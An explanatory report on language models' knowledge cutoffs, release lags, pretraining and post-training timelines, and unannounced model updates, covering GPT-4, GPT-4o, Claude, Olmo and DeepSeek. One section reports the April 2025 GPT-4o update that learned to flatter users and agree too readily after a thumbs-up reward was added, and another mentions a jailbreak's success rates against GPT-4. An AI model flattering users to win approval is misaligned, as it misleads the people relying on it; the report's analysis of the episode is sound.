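A decline like that is to be expected even if the data ends abruptly. People keep writing about an event for months or years, in follow-up reports, court coverage and encyclopedia articles. When a developer collects its data, an event from two years earlier may appear in thousands of documents and one from the previous week in only a few. The model was trained on both but may recall only the first. This makes the detected cutoff too early, as old web copies do in the Wikipedia test.

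Claude Opus 4.5 fits this pattern. The leaderboard lists its cutoff as August 2025, but its scores fell from 1.50 for events in December 2024 to 1.09 for January 2025, 0.62 for February and 0.21 for March. It still answered some questions about April, averaging 0.46, so its knowledge did not stop at the January change point.

### Which cutoff to use for lag

The benchmark's tables are a poor source for release dates, the other half of the lag calculation, because several of the listed dates conflict with the models' names. The tables list `claude-3-5-sonnet-20240620` as released on 21 August 2024, two months after the date in its name. This roughly doubles the lag from the stated cutoff of April 2024, from two months to four. They list `gpt-3.5-turbo-0125` as released on 30 November 2022, citing OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT, which predates that snapshot. Some of the stated cutoffs are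 doubtful too. The one for Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, comes from the website of a different company, Simtheory.

The developer's stated training data cutoff is the best starting point for comparing releases, along with release dates from the developer's own notes. Unlike a detected cutoff, it doesn't shift with the model's size, its tendency to refuse or the difficulty of one month's questions. Detected cutoffs are useful for checking stated ones, and as a substitute when a developer doesn't state one.

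A lag measured this way shows how soon new data can reach a released model, but it understates how old most of the model's usable knowledge is. Claude Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025, about three months after its listed cutoff and about ten months after the point where its scores began to fall.

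## GPT-4: what filled the eighteen months between data and release

GPT-4's release lag was nearly eighteen months, about four times as long as GPT-6 Astra's. OpenAI published enough dates to divide GPT-4's lag roughly into three parts, and the pretraining run was probably the shortest.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the vast majority of the model's pretraining data ends in September 2021. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* says GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. OpenAI released the model on 14 March 2023, seventeen and a half months after the end of September 2021. OpenAI did not publish the length of the pretraining run, but Epoch AI lists it as 95 days, so it would have started in late April or May 2022.

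| Period | Length | Main work | Basis for the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of September 2021 to about May 2022 | 7 to 8 months | Preparing data and the training system | What remains after subtracting the run |
| About May to August 2022 | 95 days | Pretraining | Epoch AI's figure |
| August 2022 to 14 March 2023 | 6.5 to 7.5 months | Post-training, safety testing, product work | OpenAI's dates |

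The length of the first period is the least certain. "Finished training" could include some early fine-tuning, in which case pretraining began and ended earlier and the first period was shorter.

OpenAI also notes in a footnote that the pretraining and post-training data both contain a small amount of material from after the September 2021 cutoff, but it doesn't give the exact amount or the dates. GPT-4 may therefore have had a little information about 2022, though September 2021 is still the right date for nearly all of its knowledge of the world.

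### Data that waited for the training system

In the first period OpenAI had to gather and filter text, some of it from public sources such as the internet and some licensed from other companies. According to the system card, OpenAI reduced the amount of erotic text by flagging documents with its own classifiers and a list of terms, then removing them. It kept the rest of the dataset's construction secret, citing competition and safety, so it is not known how long the gathering and filtering took.

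Preparing the data probably did not take all seven or eight months. OpenAI had spent two years rebuilding its training software and designing a supercomputer with Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. When it launched GPT-4, OpenAI explained that it had trained GPT-3.5 as a first test of the whole system. GPT-3.5 finished training in early 2022, according to OpenAI's account of how it made ChatGPT. OpenAI then fixed the bugs it had found and trained GPT-4.

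*Evaluating GPT-4's Vision Capabilities on Brazilian University Admission Exams* (2023) lists the same cutoff, September 2021, for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI may have assembled one large collection of text and used most of it to train both models. If so, much of GPT-4's early lag came from training another model first.

A developer can avoid this wait by continuing to collect and filter text during a training run. GPT-4's technical report already credits separate teams for data, pretraining, reinforcement learning and evaluation. If GPT-4's data had extended to the start of pretraining, its lag would have been about ten months.

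Developers can also add newer text during the training run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta added more recent web data in the later stages of pretraining to advance the knowledge cutoff. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model has a stated cutoff of December 2023 and came out in July 2024, about seven months later.

Text that arrives late may have less effect, because the model trains on less of it. When Pęzik and colleagues tested that Llama model, the last drop in its scores came in September 2023, three months before the stated cutoff. The late data may not be the reason, since detected cutoffs often come early anyway.

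### Three months of pretraining

Other large training runs have taken about as long as GPT-4's. *BLOOM* (2022) reports that BigScience, a collaboration of hundreds of researchers, trained its 176-billion-parameter model for three and a half months on a French public supercomputer. Epoch AI's table includes six language models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025, and each took between 89 and 104 days to train.

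More computing power can shorten a training run, but developers have mostly used it to train larger models or train on more data. Grok 3 used about 17 times as much computation as GPT-4, but its run was only five days shorter.

The most detailed public record comes from a much smaller model. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe how the Allen Institute for AI trained a model with 32 billion parameters on up to 1,024 GPUs, the chips that do most of the work in AI training. About 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished reasoning model:

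| Stage | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Main pretraining, first part, on 512 GPUs | 9.5 days |
| Main pretraining, second part, on 1,024 GPUs | 35 days |
| Further training on selected text, such as mathematics and code | 1.5 days |
| Training on long documents | 1 day |
| Post-training | 9 days |

These times include restarts after crashes. They exclude data collection and most of the research needed to find a good training method, so a developer starting from nothing would need much longer. Developers more often publish a run's cost, such as the $5.576 million DeepSeek reported for DeepSeek V3, but the cost doesn't show how many days the run took.

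The two parts of Olmo's main pretraining used about 40,700 GPU-days. With 2,048 GPUs throughout, they would have taken about 20 days instead of 44.5, assuming that doubling the number of chips exactly doubled the speed. In practice the time saved would probably be smaller, because the chips have to keep exchanging results.

Epoch AI found that training time for the largest models has grown about 1.4-fold a year, based on 38 models released since 2020 that were each among the five largest by training computation at release. It also estimated that runs longer than about nine months are a poor investment, because a developer that started later could use better algorithms and chips. If that trend continues, frontier runs would reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029.

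The six largest runs in Epoch's table show no such growth between 2023 and early 2025. But the table includes no OpenAI language model after GPT-4 and no Anthropic models, so it doesn't show how long those companies' recent runs have been.

### Seven months of post-training and testing

OpenAI reports that it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and repeated improvements before launching GPT-4. Its launch announcement describes this period as "iteratively aligning" the model, and Fortune (2023) describes it as fine-tuning for both safety and ease of use. Post-training and testing took place together, so neither has a separate documented length.

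OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022. More than 50 of them, in fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity and law, looked for ways to make early versions of GPT-4 behave badly. OpenAI used their findings to train better versions and then tested again. For example, after experts asked about making dangerous chemicals, OpenAI collected more data to teach GPT-4 to refuse such requests.

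Much of the training data required human work. Contractors wrote the examples for supervised fine-tuning and ranked several answers to the same prompt from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer, and used the predictions as rewards in reinforcement learning. This work continued until shortly before launch, and OpenAI staff tested the launch version on 10 March 2023, four days before release.

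ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, about halfway between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. OpenAI used data from ChatGPT to make GPT-4 less likely to state falsehoods, and lists feedback from ChatGPT's users among the material it used to improve the model's behaviour. Data from ChatGPT's public use was at least fourteen months newer than GPT-4's stated cutoff, and any used in the launch version reached the public within three and a half months.

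Automation can shorten some of this work. OpenAI built automatic tests for hate speech, self-harm advice and illicit advice to compare checkpoints during training. It had also begun some safety testing on earlier checkpoints before the six months started. Testing can therefore overlap with pretraining, although a mid-run checkpoint may lack abilities the finished model has.

OpenAI also automated some of the judgments that guide post-training. It gave a copy of GPT-4 a written set of rules for classifying answers, for instance as a clear refusal, an evasive refusal or a harmful response. OpenAI then used the classifications as an additional reward signal, which reduced the need for people to judge each answer.

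A developer that can forecast roughly what a model will be able to do can prepare tests and safeguards before training ends. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI forecast the model's final prediction error using smaller models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computation. It also forecast how well GPT-4 would do on a subset of programming problems. Work by outside experts is harder to speed up, because they are partly looking for problems nobody has thought to test for.

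Part of the delay was deliberate. OpenAI said one reason for the six months was its worry that launching GPT-4 could intensify the race between AI developers and weaken safety standards. Forecasters it recruited predicted that waiting another six months would reduce this risk. Safety holds, including the ones in 2026, lengthen the lag even if the model is ready.

### Access in stages

OpenAI did not publish a schedule for its product work, but much of it could have overlapped with testing. This work included training classifiers to monitor for misuse and having employees use GPT-4 for customer support, sales and programming before its public release.

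Access to GPT-4 was limited when it launched in March. ChatGPT Plus subscribers could use it up to a limit, developers had to join a waitlist, and only one partner could use image input. OpenAI expected a severe shortage of computing capacity, so more chips for running the model would probably have widened access sooner. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 became generally available to developers in July. Anyone who waited until then got a model whose main training data was at least 21 months old.

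### GPT-4 Turbo and shorter lags

GPT-4's knowledge did not become much newer while developers waited. The June 2023 snapshot, `gpt-4-0613`, still had a September 2021 cutoff.

The first large advance came with GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced on 6 November 2023, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI DevDay*. Its knowledge of world events ran to April 2023, nineteen months later than GPT-4's, although GPT-4 had launched less than eight months before Turbo was announced. The release lag fell to about six months. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would "try not to let it get that out of date again" (Gizmodo, 2023).

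The six-month lag applies to a preview version, which OpenAI planned to follow with a production-ready model within weeks. On the day it released the preview, OpenAI also released an updated GPT-3.5 Turbo whose data still ended in September 2021, more than 25 months earlier.

OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether it trained a new base model for GPT-4 Turbo or continued pretraining an existing one on newer text. Continued pretraining can save a developer from starting again, but the model may forget some of what it learned before. Researchers are still studying this method. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* describes continued pretraining of six open models, with between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, using only web dumps from after each model's original cutoff.

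The largest model in this 2026 study has about a fiftieth as many parameters as Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, so the study's results may not apply to frontier models.

Release lags since then have been shorter than GPT-4's, but they have not fallen steadily. In the table by Pęzik and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku has an August 2023 cutoff and a March 2024 release, and Llama 4 Scout has an August 2024 cutoff and an April 2025 release, so both lags are around seven months. GPT-5's lag was more than ten months, and GPT-6 Astra's was a little over four.

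The sequence OpenAI followed with GPT-4 would be hard to fit into a four-month lag. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 126 days after its stated cutoff. A 95-day pretraining run that began the day after the cutoff would have left 31 days for post-training, testing and everything else. It is more likely that OpenAI did much of the pretraining before the cutoff and added newer text later, either during the same run or by continuing to train an existing base model.

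## GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 5: changes under an unchanged name

Developers sometimes change a model without changing its name, so a list of launch dates leaves out some updates. Most known changes of this kind affected how the model answers or the software around it, and did not add newer knowledge. The clearest exception is a January 2025 update to GPT-4o, which moved its knowledge cutoff forward by seven months.

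### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Programmers who requested plain `gpt-4` got whichever snapshot OpenAI had assigned to that name, but they could also request a specific snapshot, so the update was not strictly silent.

Chen and colleagues sent both snapshots the same prompts. These are GPT-4's results on six of their eight tasks:

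| Task | Questions | Measure | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | 1,000 | Correct | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| How many happy numbers are in this range? | 500 | Correct | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Sensitive questions | 100 | Answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Opinion poll questions | 1,506 | Answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Easy programming problems | 50 | Ran as written and passed | 52.0% | 10.0% |
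| Visual puzzles | 467 | Exactly right | about 25% | 27.4% |

(A number is happy if repeatedly adding up the squares of its digits leads to 1. For 13, 1 + 9 = 10, and then 1 + 0 = 1.)

GPT-4 also fell from 86.6% to 82.4% on a US medical licensing exam, but it rose from 1.2% to 37.8% on questions that needed several Wikipedia searches. GPT-3.5 often moved in the opposite direction, improving from 49.6% to 76.2% on the prime-number questions, for example.

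Several of the largest changes were partly changes of format. The programming problems came from LeetCode, a website whose automatic judge runs submissions exactly as received. In June, GPT-4 wrapped its programs in the marks that chat windows use to display code, although the prompt asked for code only, and the judge rejected them. After Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70% of the June programs passed (35 problems), compared with 52% in March (26 problems). If we treat the two runs as independent samples, a gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The gain on the Wikipedia questions has a similar explanation. In March, GPT-4 sometimes found the right answer but didn't write it in the format the search program required.

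The prime number test had a different flaw. The first version of the study used 500 numbers, all prime, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. A critical essay, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that a model could get a perfect score on this test by always answering yes. Its own test of 500 composite numbers showed that the March model called almost everything prime, while the June model called almost everything composite. The essay concluded that neither model was checking for divisors.

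Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own, which gave the 84.0% (March) and 51.1% (June) in the table. The June model scored close to half because it answered "composite" for 98.7% of the numbers. The March score may not reflect real skill, because a simple shortcut would produce it too. About two-thirds of the composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are even or end in 5, and a model that called those composite and everything else prime would score about 84%. The shortcut would have identified none of the essay's composite numbers, which had no factor below 30. This would explain why the March model did well on Chen and colleagues' composites and badly on the essay's.

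Even so, GPT-4's behaviour had changed. When asked in March to reason step by step about the primes, it gave replies averaging 638 characters, and the reasoning raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. In June the same request produced replies averaging four characters and made almost no difference to accuracy. A popular jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safety training, also became less effective, getting GPT-4 to answer 78% of sensitive questions in March and 31% in June.

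Random variation can't explain changes this large. Between the March and June snapshots, 27% of GPT-3.5's poll answers changed. When Chen and colleagues ran the same snapshot twice, only 2.8% of answers changed for March and 7.0% for June.

The essay describes all this as a change in behaviour and finds no evidence of lost ability. It argues that a model gets its abilities from pretraining, while fine-tuning, which is cheaper and which developers repeat regularly, affects which abilities it uses. The June snapshot still had GPT-4's September 2021 cutoff, which fits this view. But whatever the cause, a product that relied on the March model's behaviour could break in June.

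### Six updates to GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list six updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT between its launch in May 2024 and the end of April 2025, not counting new features such as scheduled tasks.

| Date | Days since previous update | Main changes, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August 2024 | – | Answers that users tended to prefer |
| 3 September 2024 | 22 | Uploaded files, memory |
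| 20 November 2024 | 78 | Writing, uploaded files |
| 29 January 2025 | 70 | Newer knowledge, images, science and mathematics |
| 27 March 2025 | 57 | Following instructions, coding, clearer style |
| 25 April 2025 | 29 | Saving memories, science and mathematics, tone |

The table has one more entry than OpenAI's own count of "five major updates", and OpenAI didn't specify which entry it left out. The average gap between entries is 51 days, the same as OpenAI's average gap between launches of newly named models in 2025.

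The January update moved GPT-4o's cutoff from November 2023 to June 2024 without changing the model's name. This reduced the age of its newest knowledge from about fourteen months to about seven. OpenAI did not explain how it made the update. It may have trained a new base model or continued training the old one on newer text.

OpenAI announced these changes, but often with little detail. In August 2024 it wrote that it would like to explain exactly how the responses differed, but that measuring such differences was still a research problem. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison complained that the March 2025 update looked like a significant upgrade, yet its release notes amounted to a single tweet, which he quoted in full (Willison, 2025). In a longer entry on that update, OpenAI wrote that programmers could use the new version immediately through the alias `chatgpt-4o-latest`, but would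 have to wait some weeks for a dated model.

### The April 2025 update

OpenAI began to withdraw the last update in the table four days after the rollout started, although the update had done well in most of the company's tests. OpenAI said it had combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward signal for reinforcement learning, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily.

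OpenAI did not publish the weights it used for these signals, but a hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and a flattering one scores 0.6, so training favours the frank answer. On users' clicks, the frank answer scores 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. If clicks now count for 30% of the total, the frank answer scores 0.68 overall and the flattering one 0.69. Training then favours the flattering answer, even though it still scores lower on the main signal.

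The new version did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data it had just added to the training. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would therefore also do well in the trial. OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reactions, which it later called "the wrong call".

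The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI first made a stopgap change to the system prompt, then began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April. On 29 April, Sam Altman announced that free users had the old version back and paying users would get it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first and shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

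OpenAI also admitted that it had announced the update badly. It had expected the effect to be subtle, so it did little to publicise the update, and the release notes mentioned only small changes that made GPT-4o more proactive. Afterwards OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations, to test for sycophancy, and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch. Its release notes later listed four updates to the GPT-5 family's Instant models under unchanged names, in October 2025 and in February, March and May 2026.

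### Claude Sonnet 5 in September 2026

A study of chatbots' political judgments revealed the next change, which nobody had announced. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked Claude, Gemini and Mistral to rate 40 actions by US presidents and 15 hypothetical reforms. He did this through their ordinary chat interfaces twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026. Each day he also asked the Claude models for their knowledge cutoff.

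Sonnet 5 usually answered January 2026. On 18 to 21 September and again on the 23rd and 24th, it answered the end of August 2026. (On the 28th it gave both answers, and Vasilyev left that day out.) Its ratings and comments were also different on those six days:

| Daily average | 6 "August" days | 23 "January" days | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of comments, in characters | 82.5 | 71.0 | below 0.0001 |
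| Expected effect of the reforms, from 1 to 5 | 3.41 | 3.67 | 0.0004 |
| How contested the reforms are, from 1 to 5 | 3.49 | 3.78 | below 0.0001 |
| Presidential actions rated zero | 4.6% | 2.1% | 0.02 |

The most telling day is 22 September, in the middle of the episode, when Sonnet 5 went back to answering "January". The length of its comments and its ratings of how contested the reforms were also returned to normal that day, then departed from normal again on the 23rd.

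Vasilyev concluded that Anthropic had probably served a different model or configuration under the same name. It could have been a different model, since developers may test a new checkpoint on some users. It was not the finished Sonnet 5.5, whose self-reported cutoff was June 2026 when it was released on 28 September. If the August date were right, the model's newest data would have reached users within three weeks, compared with four months for GPT-6 Astra, but a self-reported cutoff is weak evidence.

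A changed configuration would be a simpler explanation than new weights, because one new system prompt could contain both the August date and an instruction to give fuller or more cautious answers. Sonnet 5's scores for the presidential actions hardly changed in size or confidence, which fits a new instruction somewhat better than new weights. The switching back and forth suggests that Anthropic was sending requests to two different setups, but these could have differed in their weights, their prompts or both.

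A changed configuration therefore seems more likely, though Vasilyev's data can't rule out a different model. A better test would have been to turn off web search and ask about events between February and August 2026. Correct answers would point to newer training data, because a new date in the prompt would not help the model answer those questions.

Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind an identifier, but that promise concerns the identifiers programmers use. Vasilyev chose Sonnet 5 from a menu in the chat interface, so the promise doesn't rule out a change to the model behind that name.

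Opus 5's behaviour also changed that month, when it gave more neutral ratings on five days between 15 and 21 September at both of the effort settings that Vasilyev used. At the higher setting, it rated 14.3% of the presidential actions zero on those days, compared with 2.5% on the other days before 22 September. This ended on 22 September, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Opus 5 gave the same cutoff, the end of May 2026, every day of the month, so asking for its cutoff would not have revealed the change. Anthropic's published system prompt for the model shows no change either, and the cause is unknown.

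### Detecting a change from outside

The p-values in the Sonnet 5 table come from a permutation test. For example, if a model's comments average 84 and 82 characters on two suspicious days and 70, 71 and 72 on three normal ones, the two groups differ by 12 characters on average. There are ten ways to pick two days out of five, and only the actual choice gives a difference that large, so the p-value is one in ten, which is weak evidence.

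With more days, the test can be much stronger. Vasilyev had 29 days, six of them suspicious, and calculated the difference for each of the 475,020 ways to choose six days from 29. For comment length, fewer than one in 10,000 choices gave a difference as large as the one for the six suspicious days.

The test assumes that any six days were equally likely to stand out by chance. But Sonnet 5's six days all fell within one week, and neighbouring days may resemble each other for unrelated reasons, such as the news, so the true p-values are probably somewhat higher. Testing many features also risks false positives, since about one in twenty will pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The first three results in the table would remain significant after a standard correction for 50 comparisons, but the fourth would not remain significant after a correction for three.

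Vasilyev had picked out the odd Opus 5 days by looking at the results, so testing those days against the rest would have been circular. He instead compared all the days before the release of Opus 5.5 with all the days from then on. This put four normal days in the first group, which made a difference harder to find, but 11 of the 12 measures still differed significantly at the 5% level.

A tester also has to know how much a model's answers vary when nothing has changed. On a scale from −5 to +5, two runs of the same prompt on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points on average for Claude and Gemini, and by 0.55 for Mistral. The difference was 0.08 to 0.20 points larger between runs on consecutive days, probably because Vasilyev shuffled the list of actions each day. Over the next 24 days it grew by only another 0.06 to 0.14 points, except for Mistral.

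Mistral's answers changed abruptly on 27 September. Its comments on the presidential actions grew from an average of 31 characters to 90, and its confidence in those ratings fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5. That day the company moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its chat product. It covered the move in its release notes, but doesn't state in its documentation which model the new version uses.

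Companies that build on these models can check for changes with a fixed set of tests. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes Tursio, a business search product whose prompts passed every test with an older version of GPT-4. The same prompts passed 98% of the tests with GPT-4.1 and 97.3% with GPT-4.5. Rewriting the prompts raised the GPT-4.1 pass rate to 100%. Tursio's engineers knew when to run the tests because the company was choosing a new model. To catch a silent update, they would have to run them all the time.

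Small faults can still go unnoticed even then. Tursio later put together a set of 110 questions for future moves. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests and each question takes one request, a full run has a 41% chance of missing it.

### Faults that look like updates

A fault at Anthropic began at that rate in August 2025. Users complained for weeks that Claude had got worse, and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the problem to three bugs in the systems that run the models.

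From 5 August, Anthropic's software mistakenly sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for very long inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers made the fault more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people had much worse results than others.

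The second bug, from 25 August, made some models occasionally produce Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious mistakes in code. The third affected the step that picks the next word from the model's predictions. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most likely words, and it sometimes dropped the most likely one. Both bugs could make a model's answers worse without any change to its weights.

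Anthropic began investigating only in late August. The early complaints had looked like the usual variation in feedback, and the company's own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The three bugs produced different symptoms on different systems, so the complaints did not point to one cause.

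Something similar happened in 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium on 4 March because the program seemed to freeze while the model was thinking. On 26 March, Anthropic shipped a change meant to clear Claude's earlier thinking once when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug caused the program to keep clearing it at every turn, which made Claude seem forgetful (Willison, 2026). On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt asking for shorter answers. Together with other prompt changes, this made Claude's code worse, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days later.

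None of this involved new weights or affected customers who used the models directly through the API. Anthropic's own tests again failed to reproduce the problems at first. The company that runs a model can take weeks to find out why it seems different, so users probably can't tell a new checkpoint from a fault by how the answers feel.

### How many silent updates there have been

Only one of these cases clearly looks like a change of weights without notice. On 6 June 2025, OpenAI announced that it was withdrawing a new snapshot of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, because automatic monitoring had found more responses with flagged content. OpenAI had deployed the snapshot less than a week earlier. Its release notes have no entry for the deployment, though it may have announced the change elsewhere.

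The other candidates are less clear. OpenAI listed the April 2025 update to GPT-4o but didn't mention its most important effect. On 10 January 2026 it reduced GPT-5.2's thinking time, accidentally including a setting it had meant to leave alone, and didn't explain this in its notes until 4 February. That was a change of settings, like the ones in Claude Code. The Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 episodes could be changes of either kind. A developer may also announce changes in advance without dating them. For example, OpenAI warns in its API changelog that the snapshot behind one model "will be regularly updated".

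The o4-mini snapshot is on record because it went wrong, and OpenAI might never have mentioned it if it had worked. The count of one is therefore a minimum, and the sources give no way to estimate the true number.

Unannounced changes to the knowledge cutoff are probably rarer, because newer knowledge is a selling point. When OpenAI moved GPT-4o's cutoff in January 2025, it listed that change first among the improvements.

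## DeepSeek V3 to V4: one base model, many releases

OpenAI never explained how it moved GPT-4o's cutoff forward. DeepSeek, by contrast, publishes its models' weights and long reports on how it trained them, so outsiders can often tell whether a release has a new base model or only new post-training.

DeepSeek updates its models in a slow loop, where it gathers trillions of tokens of text and trains a new base model, and a fast loop, where it trains an existing base model further. It released new base models in December 2024 and April 2026, and in the sixteen months between them it released seven models built on the first.

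### Fourteen releases

The dates below come from DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026).

| Release | Date | Days since previous | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 26 December 2024 | – | New base |
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | 25 | Post-training only |
| V3-0324 | 24 March 2025 | 63 | Probably post-training only |
| R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | 65 | Probably post-training only |
| V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | 85 | Continued pretraining |
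| V3.1-Terminus | 22 September 2025 | 32 | Probably post-training only |
| V3.2-Exp | 29 September 2025 | 7 | Continued pretraining |
| V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 63 | Probably post-training only |
| V4 (preview) | 24 April 2026 | 144 | New base |
| V4-Flash-0731 | 31 July 2026 | 98 | Post-training only |
| V4-Pro (final version) | 13 August 2026 | 13 | Probably post-training only |
| V4-Flash-Vision-Exp | 21 August 2026 | 8 | Unclear (adds image input) |
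| V4.1-Flash | 10 September 2026 | 20 | Probably a new base |
| V4.1-Flash-1017 | 17 October 2026 | 37 | Probably post-training only |

DeepSeek rarely explains the training in its log, so the entries marked "probably" are inferences. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) lists V3, R1, V3-0324 and R1-0528 as having the same architecture, which is consistent with a shared base model but doesn't prove it. V4.1-Flash has a new architecture, which usually means a new base, although DeepSeek changed part of V3's architecture without training a new base from scratch.

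The first base lasted 484 days before V4 replaced it, and V4.1-Flash followed 139 days later. The shorter gap may exaggerate how much the slow loop has sped up, because V4.1-Flash is the smallest model in its family and DeepSeek had not replaced the much larger V4-Pro by 13 November.

Programmers who used DeepSeek's aliases got each update immediately. Between December 2024 and July 2026, the alias `deepseek-chat` pointed to seven models in turn, from V3 to V4-Flash.

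### The cost of each loop

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of the network is divided into many small parts called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. About 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters are active for any one token, so it takes much less compute to train than its full size suggests.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the final training run's compute in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour). DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for pretraining, and the times below assume it used the same number throughout the run.

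| Stage | GPU-hours | Time on 2,048 chips | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | 54 days | 95.6% |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | 2.4 days | 4.3% |
| Post-training | 5,000 | 2.4 hours | 0.2% |

At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, post-training cost $10,000 and everything before it cost about $5.57 million. These figures leave out earlier research and test runs. The post-training figure also understates the full cost, because V3 learned some of its reasoning from the answers of an early R1 model, and the table omits the cost of training that model.

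DeepSeek's reported total of 2.8 million GPU-hours seems plausible. In an outside estimate, *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts about 2.5 million for a model of V3's size.

Later refreshes took more compute. R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same rental price, according to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). That is about 5% of V3's total. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's spending on post-training for V3.2 was more than 10% of the pretraining cost. If this refers to V3's pretraining, V3.2's post-training took at least 266,000 GPU-hours, more than fifty times as many as V3's.

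V3.2 also needed continued pretraining on 946 billion tokens, which would add roughly 170,000 GPU-hours at V3's rate of about 180,000 per trillion tokens. Going from V3.1-Terminus to V3.2 therefore took at least 436,000 GPU-hours in all. Refreshes thus ranged from about 5% of the GPU-hours used to train V3, for R1, to about 16% or more, for V3.2.

Even the V3.2 work would take only about nine days on 2,048 chips. DeepSeek's releases were usually one to three months apart, so most of the time between them probably went to other work, such as preparing tasks, trying methods and testing.

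V4 shows how expensive the slow loop has become. A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic in a training run at six operations per active parameter per token. For V3, that gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, while V4-Flash has 13 billion and was trained on 32 trillion. Pretraining both would take about 12.2 × 10^24 operations, 3.7 times as many as V3. With V3's chips and efficiency, that would take about 200 days, so DeepSeek probably used more chips or faster ones.

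### Learning from answers a program can check

R1 is the best-documented example of the fast loop. DeepSeek began with an experimental model, R1-Zero, which it made from V3's base model by reinforcement learning alone, without showing it any worked solutions. The questions came from mathematics, programming, science and logic, and a program could check every answer. Each training step went as follows:

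1. The system picked 32 questions.
2. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, with its reasoning before the final answer.
3. A program scored the answers. In mathematics, an answer earned 1 if it matched the answer key and 0 if it didn't. For programming problems, the system ran the code on test cases. The model also earned a reward for keeping to the required format.
4. The system compared each answer with the other 15 answers to the same question.
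5. Training changed the weights so that better-than-average answers became more likely and worse-than-average ones less likely.

The comparison in step 4 uses a number called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward for the question) / standard deviation of those rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, ignoring the reward for format. Each right answer has an advantage of +1.73, and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

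Two safeguards keep the model from changing too fast. One limits how much a single update can change the probability of an answer, and the other penalises the model for moving too far from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest version of the model every 400 training steps.

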